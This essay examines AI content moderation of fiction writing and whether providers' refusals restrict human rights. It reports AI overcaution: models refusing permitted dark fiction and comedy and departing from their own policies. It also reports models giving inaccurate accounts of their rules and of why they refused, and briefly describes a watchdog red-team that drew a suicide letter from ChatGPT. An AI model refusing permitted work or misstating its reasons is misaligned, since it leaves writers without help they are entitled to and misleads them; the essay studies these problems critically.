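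The same difficulty arises with extremism. OpenAI forbids content that praises or aids violent extremist movements but allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion. A recruiter in a novel has to be persuasive, or readers will not understand why a character joins him. His speech is neither factual nor discouraging, and someone could copy it from the novel and use it to recruit people. OpenAI's example of a forbidden text is a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. That is very different from a scene in a novel, and the company gives no example closer to the boundary.

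Self-harm is different because the right response depends on whether the user is at risk, as well as on the text. OpenAI wants its model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that a user is at risk, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and the model should offer help instead of naming a shop. But a writer who types a despairing first-person monologue without saying it belongs to a character gives the model much the same evidence.

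In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a request is unclear and otherwise permissible, and never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Crime writers therefore don't have to defend their intent when they ask about bombs, but the model also doesn't invite them to explain, so they have to know that an explanation might help.

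On some subjects, writers can get help editing text that a model would refuse to write. OpenAI reasons that correcting or translating a passage adds little risk when the user already has it and could use other tools. Its models are therefore allowed to fix the grammar in a sex scene they would not have drafted, but not to add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts of it.

That condition is hardest on the man who had a stroke and writes in fragments, because he needs the system to supply the missing parts. Under this rule, writers who can already produce more of a scene alone can get more help with it.

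### Other providers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Novelists are likely to notice the difference in borderline cases. A model that relies on judgement may handle an unusual narrator better than one that sorts requests into categories, but the writer has less written policy to cite when that model refuses.

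The makers of image generators have written the bluntest rules. In 2024, Riccio and colleagues compared the published guidelines of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe, and found that all five forbade violence, hate, explicit sexual content and anything "shocking". Goya's prints of wartime atrocities would probably break at least two of those rules. The researchers objected that what people find shocking varies by culture, so applying the category always depends on someone's taste.

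Chinese providers work under state rules on "core socialist values", and tests suggest that these rules affect what their models will write. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model often refused subjects that are heavily censored in China, while OpenAI's models did not. A novelist writing about such a subject might do much better with an American system, if she could get access to one.

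### Adult mode and teenagers

OpenAI has been discussing a more permissive setting for adults since 2024. It wrote in the Model Spec that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It still intended to prohibit sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for adult users, and people expected it that December.

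Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that OpenAI still had not launched the adult-content feature, had postponed it several times and no longer gave a launch date. ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied.

The long wait has confused people. ChatGPT told one user who asked about the promised change that it would never allow explicit content again, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. This is a single complaint, but any model can be wrong about its own rules, and it has no special access to its maker's plans. Writers who ask it what they may write could give up a scene that the policy allows.

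Meanwhile, OpenAI has tightened the rules for younger users. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for people aged 13 to 17 that limits content about suicide and self-harm and romantic or sexual chats (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if it estimates that they are under 18.

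OpenAI had been under pressure to do something like this. Ortutay recalls that researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write a suicide letter to their parents and give detailed plans for drug use and self-injury. Suicide letters also appear in novels, and the wording might be identical, so the provider has to decide whether to write one based on what it believes about the person asking.

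The system may mistake an adult for a teenager and stop helping with a story it helped with last week. Some teenagers also write dark fiction, often about the subjects that the new version restricts.

### What comedians found in 2023

The most detailed evidence from working writers comes from comedy. Mirowski and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, recruited twenty professional comedians who already used AI. Ten took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write usable material with ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

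Several comedians said that the systems had taken over their job of deciding what to cut. A comedian normally writes something too cruel or too crude first, then makes that decision. One participant complained that the models begin to do this "before you have a chance to explore". Another said that writers moderate themselves and won't use the bad parts. A third thought that if there had to be filters, the performers should set them.

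Four of the comedians also said they could not get sexually suggestive material, and three said they could not get offensive jokes. Another, whose act has dark parts, said the system stopped producing anything because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". A rule about users at risk can lead a system to mistake a comedian's dark material for a sign of real danger.

The refusals affected some people more than others. One woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the system replied instead that it was committed to respect and inclusion. Another participant noticed that it readily wrote a monologue from the perspective of a white man but not one about an Asian woman. A third said he had to find ways around the words "white supremacy" and "terrorist" because he could not use them. He expected writers of colour to have this problem more often, because they are more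 likely to write about such things.

Twenty people are too few to support a percentage, and they were not typical, since most comedians did not use AI in 2023. The researchers had also predicted complaints about censorship before they began, and asked about moderation directly. But their employer made one of the products they tested, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, and the participants' examples are specific enough to take seriously.

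The comedians were disappointed by the quality of the writing as well as the censorship. On a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent, they gave the systems an average of 54.6 as creative tools. Many said the jokes were bland, and one compared them to cruise-ship material from the 1950s. This complaint is hard to separate from the one about moderation, because someone who asks a model for a savage joke and gets a weak one can't tell whether its restrictions softened the joke or it is just bad at comedy.

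### Whose words the filters catch

Other audits from the same period tested the filters themselves. In 2024, Mahomed and co-authors used OpenAI's automated moderation system to check television shows that had already been broadcast. According to Dai and colleagues, the system flagged more violence than the shows' age ratings, which are human judgements of the same stories, would suggest.

Dai and colleagues also cite audits that found several providers' moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag content related to identity. Mirowski and colleagues describe a similar pattern on social media, where hate-speech detectors have suppressed posts by drag queens and queer communities and posts in African-American Vernacular English.

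This is probably because abuse and testimony about it use the same words. A gay character who reclaims a slur uses the same word as the man who shouts it at him. Filters that rely more on words than on context will flag both, and the people who most need the word for their stories are often those it has been used against.

Riccio and colleagues found a similar pattern in image models. They tried 161 prompts about people who might face social stigma on five models, which blocked 24 percent of the 805 attempts. The researchers chose the prompts to probe sensitive areas, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Microsoft's version of DALL-E 3 blocked the most and Midjourney the fewest. Among the prompts about appearance and character, the models most often blocked "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person". No published guideline forbade either prompt, which shows that a system can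 treat a kind of person as unsafe content without a public rule to that effect.

These results are from 2024 and earlier, and providers have since replaced nearly all the models tested, so the comedians' complaint about identity may no longer hold in the same form. The later tests compared subjects rather than authors, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Have refusals become rarer?

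In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would prioritize "intellectual freedom" in its moderation, and it later said that GPT-5 refuses fewer requests than earlier models. Dai and colleagues were able to check the claim about GPT-5 from outside the company.

The study covered 421 social issues, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. The researchers gathered about 3,100 English Wikipedia texts on these issues and translated them into Chinese. Every two weeks, a program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat the texts and recorded any refusals. It also ran the texts through OpenAI's moderation filter.

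During the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent depending on the system. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which supports OpenAI's statement. But some refusals increased without announcement. In August, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse texts related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse texts about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the drugs. The researchers could not tell whether the two were connected.

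These sudden changes may matter more to a novelist than the average does. A book can take years, and a model that helped with the first half may refuse to help with the second. She is unlikely to hear about the change in advance. In 2025, OpenAI stopped writing a blog post for every revision of its policy, as it explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, though it still publishes the new versions. A change in training or in a filter might not appear in the policy at all.

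These refusal rates may also not apply to dark fiction, because the texts were Wikipedia articles. The researchers chose them for their neutral tone, so that a refusal would reflect the subject and not the style. Dark fiction is far from neutral, so models could well refuse it more often. But they may refuse an obvious story less often than a bare request to repeat a text about terrorism.

Even a low refusal rate can be noticeable over a long project. If each request had an independent 2 percent chance of refusal, a writer who made sixty requests for one chapter would have about a 70 percent chance of being refused at least once. But refusals cluster by subject, so most people who write with AI may never get one, while someone writing about a suicide pact gets them repeatedly. An average across all users would make that writer's problem look negligible.

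More recent figures measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's own rules, the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe tested this with 596 short conversations covering every part of the Model Spec that involves text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent.

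A model that broke the rules in this test might have been too strict, too permissive or wrong about something unrelated, such as following a business's instructions. The paper warns against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and another OpenAI model did the grading. Still, a score of 87 percent means that the model departed from the written policy in about one test in eight. The prompts were also simple and ordinary, unlike a request for a long scene with a hateful narrator. A provider can therefore have a generous policy on fiction but a model that does not follow it, so a novelist may be refused a scene that the policy allows.

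Open refusals have probably become rarer since the comedians used ChatGPT in 2023, at least for adults using OpenAI's models, but the direct evidence ends with models from 2025 and concerns other kinds of writing. Some of the decline may also come from models learning to give safe completions, so that a request they once refused may now get a milder story. A program that counts refusals will record this as a success. Detecting the change would require comparing what writers asked for with what they received, which takes far longer than searching for the words "I can't help with that".

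None of these studies followed writers over time, either. Providers have records of refused requests, but the records do not show whether a writer who stopped asking wrote the scene without AI, moved to another system, or dropped the book. Other writers never ask, because a friend told them it would not work or because an earlier refusal embarrassed them, so their novels do not appear in any count. To survey these writers, researchers would have to find people who gave up on a story and ask them why.

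## Is a provider's refusal a restriction of the user's freedom?

When an AI system refuses to write a massacre scene for a novelist, she will probably call it censorship, and the provider can answer that only governments censor. They may be talking about different things. She could mean that the refusal violates the Covenants, that her government has a duty to protect her from it, or that it leaves her less able to exercise her rights. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the last of these would be an adverse human rights impact, whether or not anyone has broken a treaty. Each claim needs its own argument because one can be true without the others.

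Companies do restrict art in the everyday sense. Shaheed listed production companies, distributors, retailers, sponsors and corporations in general among those who create obstacles to it "in their own spheres of influence". She reported that some sponsors got works they found too controversial removed from competitions and magazines. A provider that declines to draft a scene imposes a private restriction of this kind, one that comes from a company or person rather than the state. But Shaheed's list also includes parents' associations, which the ICCPR does not bind. She gives good reason to take private restrictions seriously, but leaves open who is responsible for them.

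### When the state stands behind a refusal

Since the Covenants bind states, a refusal violates them only if a state is responsible for it. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that public authorities at national, regional or local level can all make the state responsible, and that semi-state bodies sometimes can too. Suppose a town library offers residents an AI writing service and instructs it to keep violence out of every story. The town has made that rule and has to justify it, even though a private company built the model. A government-controlled provider might count as a semi-state body. On such bodies, the committee cites a 1982 case about Finland's state-controlled broadcaster.

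A law or an official order to refuse is also an easy case. Government pressure is harder, because the company can always say that it agreed. Aswad (2016), in *The Role of U.S. Technology Companies as Enforcers*, examines a voluntary code of conduct that the European Commission issued in May 2016 with Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft. The companies undertook to remove what the EU defines as hate speech. If a government agreed a similar code with AI providers, and they began to refuse monologues by hateful characters, the government would have helped to choose which fiction to block. The three-part test should therefore apply, even though the code was voluntary.

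General comment No. 34 does not say how much official pressure makes the state responsible for a provider's refusal. A sensible test would be whether the provider would have refused this kind of text anyway, and whether the official had some leverage over the provider. A minister who complains in a speech that chatbots have become too gloomy has only expressed an opinion. If the same minister telephones the provider, names the massacre scenes and mentions a licence that is due for renewal, the state and the company are both responsible for the refusals that follow. A law with heavy fines and vague terms falls somewhere between these cases. The state is responsible for the blocking that such a law predictably causes, although the provider chose how much to block beyond what the law requires.

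The novelist would struggle to prove any of this, because a refusal after a phone call looks the same on her screen as any other. In a later essay, Aswad urges social media platforms to resist illicit government pressure under global free-expression standards, but acknowledges that companies adopt those standards voluntarily.

Without a law, an order or serious pressure, the refusal is the provider's own and violates neither Covenant.

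### When the state must protect the user

The novelist can still argue that her government should have stepped in. But under paragraph 7 of General comment No. 34, the state's duty to protect applies only where the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities". The UN Human Rights Committee does not explain the phrase. It is easy to apply in extreme cases. The state must act against a gang that threatens to kill a novelist, but it need not act against a friend who won't read her manuscript.

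The committee cites *Gauthier v. Canada* (1999) for this duty. In that case, a private association of journalists controlled access to the press facilities in Parliament, a public institution that had no substitute. An AI provider controls access to its own product, so the novelist's claim is weaker. Two decisions from Strasbourg show more precisely what she would need to prove.

#### The shopping centre

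The centre of Washington, a new town in the north-east of England, is a shopping mall, the Galleries. A public corporation built the mall and sold it in 1987 to a private company, Postel. In March 1998 Eileen Appleby and her family set up two stands at the entrance to collect signatures against a plan to build a college on a local playing field. Postel's security guards made them stop. The manager later said the owner maintained "strict neutrality" on political and religious issues. Postel had let the Salvation Army collect money and British Gas advertise in the mall.

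The campaigners complained that Britain had failed to protect them from Postel. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by six votes to one in *Case of Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). The judges accepted that a state may have to protect expression even in disputes between private parties, but held that Article 10 of the European Convention does not give people "any freedom of forum". They also gave weight to Postel's property rights. The campaigners could still knock on doors, use the old town centre or approach the local press, and they had submitted 3,200 letters of objection.

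The judges allowed for an exception where exclusion from property prevented "any effective exercise" of freedom of expression or destroyed the essence of the right. A state might then have to regulate the property. Their example was a town that a single private body controls entirely.

Judge Maruste dissented, arguing that a government should not be able to shed its responsibility for free expression by privatising a town centre, and that an owner's unlimited right to eject people no longer suited modern society. His argument relied heavily on the public money and planning behind the Galleries, so it applies poorly to software that a company developed for itself, although his objection to ejecting people without a reason applies better.

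#### The satellite dish

Adnan Khurshid Mustafa and Weldan Tarzibachi, a couple from Iraq, rented a flat in a suburb of Stockholm with their three children. They watched television in Arabic and Farsi through a satellite dish on the outside wall. A new landlord told them to remove it, citing a clause in the lease. They took it down and built an iron stand on the kitchen floor, with an arm that held the dish out through a small window. An engineer found it very stable and suggested adding a steel wire, which they did. A rent tribunal sided with the family, but an appeal court ended the lease, and in June 2006 they moved to a town about 110 kilometres away.

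In *Case of Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), Sweden argued that a family's eviction over a satellite dish was a private contract dispute. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed, holding Sweden responsible because the eviction resulted from a Swedish court's ruling. The family had no other way to receive the programmes, and foreign newspapers and radio could not replace them. The landlord preferred to assess the risk of dishes in general rather than check each one, but the judges gave this little weight because the family's dish was safe. They also said that freedom to receive information covers "cultural expressions as well as pure entertainment", which is useful to anyone whose complaint concerns a novel.

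#### What the two cases mean for a refusal

The campaigners had other ways to reach people, while the family had no substitute for their programmes. The novelist would almost certainly lose by that standard, because she can write the chapter by hand or try another system. A court that did not require a shopping mall to admit petitioners is unlikely to require a provider to let its model write a massacre. The man who had a stroke and writes in fragments has a better case. If no system he can use will write the central scenes of his novel, and nobody else can help him write them, he comes close to the exception in *Appleby*.

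The Swedish case also depended on a court's involvement, and an ordinary refusal involves no judge. But suppose a provider closes the novelist's account over the massacre scenes and she sues. If the court upholds the closure on the terms of service alone and gives her freedom of expression no real weight, she can argue that the state has taken part in restricting it. That argument would have limited force, because the Strasbourg judges gave particular importance to the family's loss of their home.

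### Newsprint

The Americas have a more explicit rule. Article 13(3) of the OAS's *American Convention on Human Rights* forbids indirect restrictions on expression, including the "abuse of government or private controls over newsprint", radio frequencies or equipment for disseminating information. It also forbids restricting expression by any other means that tend to impede the circulation of ideas.

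The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted the clause in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85 (1985), which concerned a Costa Rican law requiring journalists to join a professional association. The court held that a state must ensure that private controls do not produce the restrictions the clause forbids. It added that monopolies or oligopolies in media ownership might, in practice, create such restrictions without direct state action. It also noted that neither the ICCPR nor the European Convention has a comparable clause.

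Newsprint is a better comparison for an AI system than a shopping mall. A newspaper needs paper to exist, so whoever controls the paper can stop an edition from being printed. The drafters evidently saw that controlling supplies could silence people as effectively as controlling what they publish.

Still, the clause condemns *abuse* of private controls. If one paper merchant among twenty refuses to supply a newspaper he dislikes, he is hardly abusing a control, because the newspaper can buy from the others. The clause names equipment used to disseminate information, so a user would have to argue that writing software falls under "any other means". The duty also falls on the state. A user in Mexico could invoke the clause against Mexico, but the United States, where her provider probably has its headquarters, has never ratified the convention. CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression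 in Buenos Aires, concludes that Inter-American standards could also serve as a baseline for private companies, but this is a proposal about good practice and does not bind them.

Even where a state has to act, it need not order a provider to write the scene, and it probably should not, because a government that can dictate which stories a model must write has a dangerous power over fiction. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) has the same worry about letting states choose social media platforms' algorithms, and prefers antitrust measures or public grants that would give people more places to speak. For AI systems, a state could encourage competition and require providers to tell users when they have altered a text and to let them take their drafts elsewhere, none of which requires an official to judge how the commander is portrayed.

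### The argument that a refusal is an adverse impact

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the UN Guiding Principles, defines an adverse human rights impact as occurring when an action "removes or reduces the ability of an individual" to enjoy their human rights. This is a much lower bar than a treaty violation because it requires neither a state nor an unlawful act and has no minimum size. The guide grades impacts by severity, which depends on how grave they are, how many people they affect and how fully they can be remedied.

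The case for counting refusals runs as follows:

1. Writing fiction with an AI system is an exercise of freedom of expression and of the right to take part in cultural life.
2. A company can reduce a person's ability to enjoy those rights, even though the treaties do not bind it.
3. A refusal is an action of the provider.
4. A refusal reduces the user's ability to enjoy those rights.
5. Therefore, a refusal is an adverse human rights impact.

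The treaty texts and general comments support the first premise, at least where the user directs the work. The guide supports the second, since it includes customers among the people whose rights a company can affect.

When a model could write a scene but declines, it does so because of the provider's choices, unlike a model that writes wooden dialogue because of a limitation. This is a reply to the objection, against the third premise, that a refusal is an omission because the provider has only not written something. The provider may not have intended the particular refusal, but the definition does not require intention.

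Several authorities accept that a provider's refusal can restrict the user's freedom, or come close to accepting it. Aswad holds that companies offering general-purpose AI services should respect freedom of expression in their operations, which presupposes that those operations can harm it. The 2026 position paper *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* treats providers' usage policies as private governance of speech that directly affects what users can seek, receive and impart. The Council of Europe warns that badly designed filters and guardrails risk becoming undue influence, manipulation "or, in the worst case, censorship".

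All of them make most sense if one compares the system that refuses with a system that would have helped. The fourth premise depends on that comparison, and it is the argument's weak point.

### Reduced compared with what?

If the AI system had complied, the novelist could have had a draft of her chapter by lunchtime. After the refusal, she can still write it herself, as novelists always have. The refusal therefore leaves her able to do less than she could with a system that complied, but no less than she could before AI systems existed. The UN definition does not specify which comparison is right.

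A refusal can be compared with having a willing tool or with having no tool, but neither baseline is satisfactory. If the baseline is a willing tool, every shortcoming of a product becomes a human rights matter, including a monthly fee, a length limit and poor Welsh output. If the baseline is no tool, a provider could never harm anyone's expression by refusing, because users would be no worse off than before the tool existed. This would hold even if the provider declined every story with a Muslim hero. That can't be right, because a company that chooses to serve the public can wrong people by excluding them from the service.

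Brown's discussion of social media suggests a baseline between these two, namely what the system would ordinarily have done. In Brown's view, a platform that deliberately hides a post interferes with the person who wrote it, much as it would by removing the post. If an algorithm merely predicts that few people will find the post engaging, it is harder to say that the platform has wronged anyone, because free speech is traditionally a right against interference and not a claim to assistance. An AI system ordinarily writes the fiction that people ask for, so a rule that singles out some subjects resembles hiding a post, while a dull draft is more like the case where the algorithm predicts little engagement.

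The analogy to a platform hiding a user's post is imperfect, because the user has already written the post. Brown observes that people remain free to ask a chatbot anything, even if it is programmed not to answer. Whether its refusal counts as interference depends on what kind of thing an AI system is, and comparing it with older suppliers that writers have relied on helps to clarify this.

#### The pen and the word processor

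A pen maker that stops selling red ink doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. But suppose a pen dried up whenever its owner started a sentence about killing. She would say the maker was interfering with her writing, even if she had managed with pencils before. The maker sold her a pen for general writing and then kept control over what she wrote with it.

A word processor is more like an AI system than the pen is, because it may stay connected to its maker after the sale. A word processor without a thesaurus lacks a feature, but one that froze at the word "massacre" would be as bad as the pen.

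In both examples, the writer supplies every word and the tool hinders her, but a novelist who asks for a draft wants the system to supply the words. The comparison therefore fits best when the novelist has written the chapter herself and the system will not correct its spelling. It is less convincing when she has only an idea and wants the system to write two thousand words.

#### The printer, the publisher and the ghostwriter

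A printer reproduces a text that already exists, so an author whose novel is refused by one of a city's thirty printers can take it to another and lose only an afternoon. The same refusal does far more harm in a city with only one printer, because his taste decides what anyone there can print.

Publishers reject most of what they receive, and few authors would call a rejection a human rights impact. A rejected author was asking for money, reputation and judgement that belonged to the publisher. Publishers also exercise their own freedom of expression when they choose what to publish. *Is Fox News a Breach of Human Rights?* (2016) finds that this freedom significantly complicates applying the UN Guiding Principles to media companies.

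A ghostwriter may refuse to write a client's chapter about a massacre because he finds the commander in it repulsive. Forcing him to write it would restrict his freedom far more than his refusal restricts the client's. Ghostwriting is also the job most like what an AI system does, since both involve writing to someone else's instructions. But the two cases differ, because no employee of the AI provider has to imagine the massacre, and no ghostwriter works for millions of clients at once under a single set of rules.

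#### A usable baseline

An AI system does a ghostwriter's work, but the provider of a general-purpose system offers it to almost anyone for almost any kind of writing, much as a software company offers a word processor. A refusal should therefore be compared with what the same system does for other writers. If it will draft scenes of a wedding, a burglary and a battle, but not a massacre that the killer enjoys, the provider has made a general offer and withdrawn part of it because of what a story contains. Monthly fees and poor performance in Welsh do not count as restrictions under this test, because neither depends on the story's content. Unequal service between languages may, however, raise a separate question of discrimination.

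The definition concerns the user's ability to enjoy her rights, and access to a particular product is not a human right. A refusal reduces her ability to write only if her remaining ways of writing the scene are worse. If another system gives her an equally good draft five minutes later, the refusal has hardly affected her. The fourth premise is therefore true of some refusals and false, or barely true, of many others.

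### What the user can do instead

Writing unaided is a good alternative for the novelist, although it takes her more time and she perhaps loses some ideas that she would have had while disagreeing with a draft. The man who had a stroke may not have this alternative at all. The same refusal can therefore be trivial for one user and serious for another, although the provider sees the same request from both.

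Other providers give the novelist more choice only if their rules differ. If they all decline to voice a contented murderer, she can't get that help by switching. The number of apps can also overstate her choice, because several may run on the same model and refuse the same request. The Council of Europe finds that market power is most concentrated among the companies that build the underlying models, since few have the necessary talent, data and computing power. More companies adapt those models into particular tools, but they depend on the model builders.

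Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence. If a writer runs one on her own computer, no provider can filter her chapter or close her account. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people with the right skills can retrain it. She needs suitable hardware and the patience to set it up, and the model may write worse prose than the one that refused her request. The Council of Europe counts open models as a partial remedy for concentration, but warns that they bring their own risks when nobody vets or maintains them. Open models weaken the claim that refusals silence anyone, though less so for people without technical skills.

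The timing of a refusal also matters. A user refused on her first evening can choose another system before she has invested anything, but after two years the system may hold her notes, her characters' histories and three hundred pages of discussion about tone. The Council of Europe describes a "lock-in" effect because users cannot easily move their history of interactions from one product to another. If the provider changes its rules at that point, a rival is a much poorer alternative than it would have been at the start.

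A user can act on these alternatives only if she knows she needs one, and a misleading explanation for a refusal may leave her trying to fix the wrong problem. In the monitoring study by Dai and colleagues, nearly 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with about 5 percent of GPT-5's. Other refusals cited legal risk, which the researchers doubted because the texts came from Wikipedia. If a refusal cites a chapter's length when the real obstacle is the massacre it depicts, the writer may cut good pages for nothing.

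### From an open refusal to a closed account

Providers can do worse things than decline a request. The UN guide's measures of severity help rank these actions, especially the measure of how far anyone can restore what the user has lost.

An open refusal is usually the mildest case, because the novelist keeps everything she had and knows she has been refused. The harm may still add up across users, since a single rule can affect everyone who wants to write that kind of scene, and the number of people affected matters under the guide, but most of them can make up for the loss themselves.

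Softening a chapter without telling the user is worse than refusing to write it, because she does not know there is anything to fix. If she publishes the chapter, she conveys an idea she never meant to, which affects her freedom to impart ideas more directly than a refusal does. The baseline problem is also easier here, because a writer without an AI system would have known what was in her own chapter.

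Closing an account takes away the permitted uses of the tool along with the disputed one. If the novelist's account is closed over one massacre scene, she also loses help with her research notes, her letters and a children's story. The closure resembles the Swedish eviction in that the penalty extends well beyond the original disagreement. She can recover from most of this, with some effort, if she can export her drafts and open an account with another provider.

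The gravest step a provider can take is to delete text that belongs to the user. Destroying a novelist's manuscript plainly reduces her ability to express herself, even if she has never used AI, so this argument doesn't depend on a right to a tool that complies. If she has no other copy, the loss is permanent. Her text includes passages that the system drafted and she adopted. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of six AI services including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, found that all six let users keep their rights in their inputs and give them rights in the outputs. When a filter removes a new draft from the screen before she has decided to keep it, the effect is closer to an open refusal. Closing an account that holds her only drafts combines the two worst outcomes, because she loses both the service and her work.

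This ranking describes typical cases. Quietly replacing one swear word does less harm than openly refusing to help the stroke survivor with his last four chapters.

### The provider's freedom not to write

A provider can reply that it has freedoms too. In paragraph 10 of General comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee states that freedom to express an opinion "necessarily includes freedom not to express one's opinion". The provider might argue that if the state may not make a person profess a belief, nobody should make a company write a murderer's boasts.

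The paragraph helps the provider less than it seems to, because it is about opinions and the commander's opinions are not the company's. Also, the ICCPR protects only individuals, so a company has no rights of its own under it, although its employees do. The provider's position is stronger at the European Court of Human Rights, where companies can rely on Article 10 and on the property rights that helped Postel.

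The argument for a provider's right to refuse is stronger still in the United States. Brown describes a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Florida from forcing newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as expressive. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors argue that AI companies may likewise use their models to guide the creation of speech to fit their own preferences and ideologies. On that view, a provider's refusal is an editorial decision, much like a publisher's.

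Brown doubts that every such decision expresses something. American courts have traditionally asked whether the actor intended to convey a message and whether an audience would recognise it. A guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual may convey no particular message to the user. The novelist who reads that the system can't help with her request probably learns nothing about the provider's view of massacres, and may think something has gone wrong.

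The provider also has little reason to fear that it will seem to speak through her book, because readers do not take the output of a general-purpose tool for its maker's voice. They do not attribute a ransom note to the company whose word processor produced it, and a reader who hates the commander will blame the novelist. The providers' terms fit this view, since a company that gives the user rights in the text cannot easily call that text its own statement.

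The reply is weaker for text in a chat window than for text in print. Providers give their chatbots names and personalities, and a screenshot of a hateful monologue can embarrass the company before anyone learns that it came from a war novel. The user can answer that this is a matter of reputation, not conscience, but companies may reasonably care about their reputations.

The objection to compelled help does not depend on who readers think wrote the text, either. A printer may object to setting a text in type even though everyone knows he did not write it. People who work for a provider may feel the same about building a machine that describes massacres well. Their objection deserves respect, and it is a strong reason for a government not to order the company to write such scenes. But a user can still lose something when a provider refuses within its rights, as the stroke survivor does if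 he is left without an ending for his novel.

A provider's appeal to its own freedom is most persuasive when it has exercised that freedom openly. A company that sells bedtime stories for five-year-olds has made an editorial choice that every customer can see, so a novelist has no complaint if its app refuses to write a massacre scene. A provider that invites users to write whatever they like has a harder time arguing that its offer never included a certain kind of narrator.

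## What do human rights standards for business ask of a provider?

A provider that refuses to write the massacre scene breaks neither Covenant, though it may leave some users less able to write. The main standard for how companies should handle such effects is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor working for the UN Secretary-General, developed the 31 principles in a six-year project. The Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011.

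They are not law. Under their opening section, nothing in them creates a new obligation under international law, and the novelist could not sue a provider merely for ignoring them. A provider that ignored them would risk criticism from users, investors and UN experts, and might lose a government contract that required compliance.

### The responsibility to respect

Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any adverse impacts in which they are involved. This responsibility doesn't depend on which treaties a company's government has joined. Under Principle 12, these rights include those in both Covenants. An American provider should therefore respect the right to take part in cultural life, although the United States never ratified the ICESCR. Likewise, a Chinese provider should respect freedom of expression as the ICCPR defines it.

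Principle 13 separates impacts that a company causes or contributes to from impacts that another business causes but that are linked to the company's products. The official commentary counts omissions as well as actions among a company's activities, so a refusal counts as an activity whichever of the two it is. If the provider trained its model to turn down the commander, the provider causes any impact that follows. If the maker of a school writing app told the model to keep violence out of every story, the app maker causes the impact, and the provider should use what influence it has to reduce it. For instance, the provider could require app makers to tell users about the limits they add.

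The responsibility to respect human rights applies to companies of every size, but small ones can meet it by simpler means. Two people selling a horror-writing app might call a dozen authors, while a provider with hundreds of millions of users would need a permanent team. Neither can make up for infringing rights by doing good elsewhere, such as giving schools free accounts.

Every company should have a public commitment that its most senior leaders have approved, human rights due diligence, and a way to remedy the harm it causes. Due diligence here means a continuing effort to find, prevent and account for adverse impacts.

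### How the idea reached content rules

Ruggie's principles apply to all kinds of business, from mines and clothing factories to software companies, and contain no guidance on which speech a company should allow. David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, addressed that question in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018). He recommended that social media companies stop justifying their rules by the needs of a "community" and write human rights standards into their terms of service. They would then apply the same tests of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind states under Article 19(3).

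Evelyn Douek (2018), a scholar of online speech, called this the first UN report on the regulation of user-generated content. The following year, Douek (2019) recalled in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that the idea had been fairly far from the mainstream, but by then opinion had shifted. The companies had shown little enthusiasm at first. Kaye visited several of them, but only one of the 50 written submissions he received came from a company.

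Kaye adapted the tests to companies' own rules. For legality, the rules should be clear enough for users to predict what breaks them. For necessity, a company should disclose what it considers in deciding a case and when it uses milder measures, such as warnings or age limits. He also wanted companies to seek the views of historically silenced communities before changing a policy. He argued that companies would benefit in practice, because following human rights standards puts them in a stronger position to resist a government that demands censorship.

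In a second report that year, published as a UN General Assembly document, Kaye applied the same approach to AI. He asked companies to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before using it, to open it to outside audits, and to have people review complaints. But he was writing about AI that ranks, recommends and removes what other people have said, at a time when hardly anyone used AI to write fiction.

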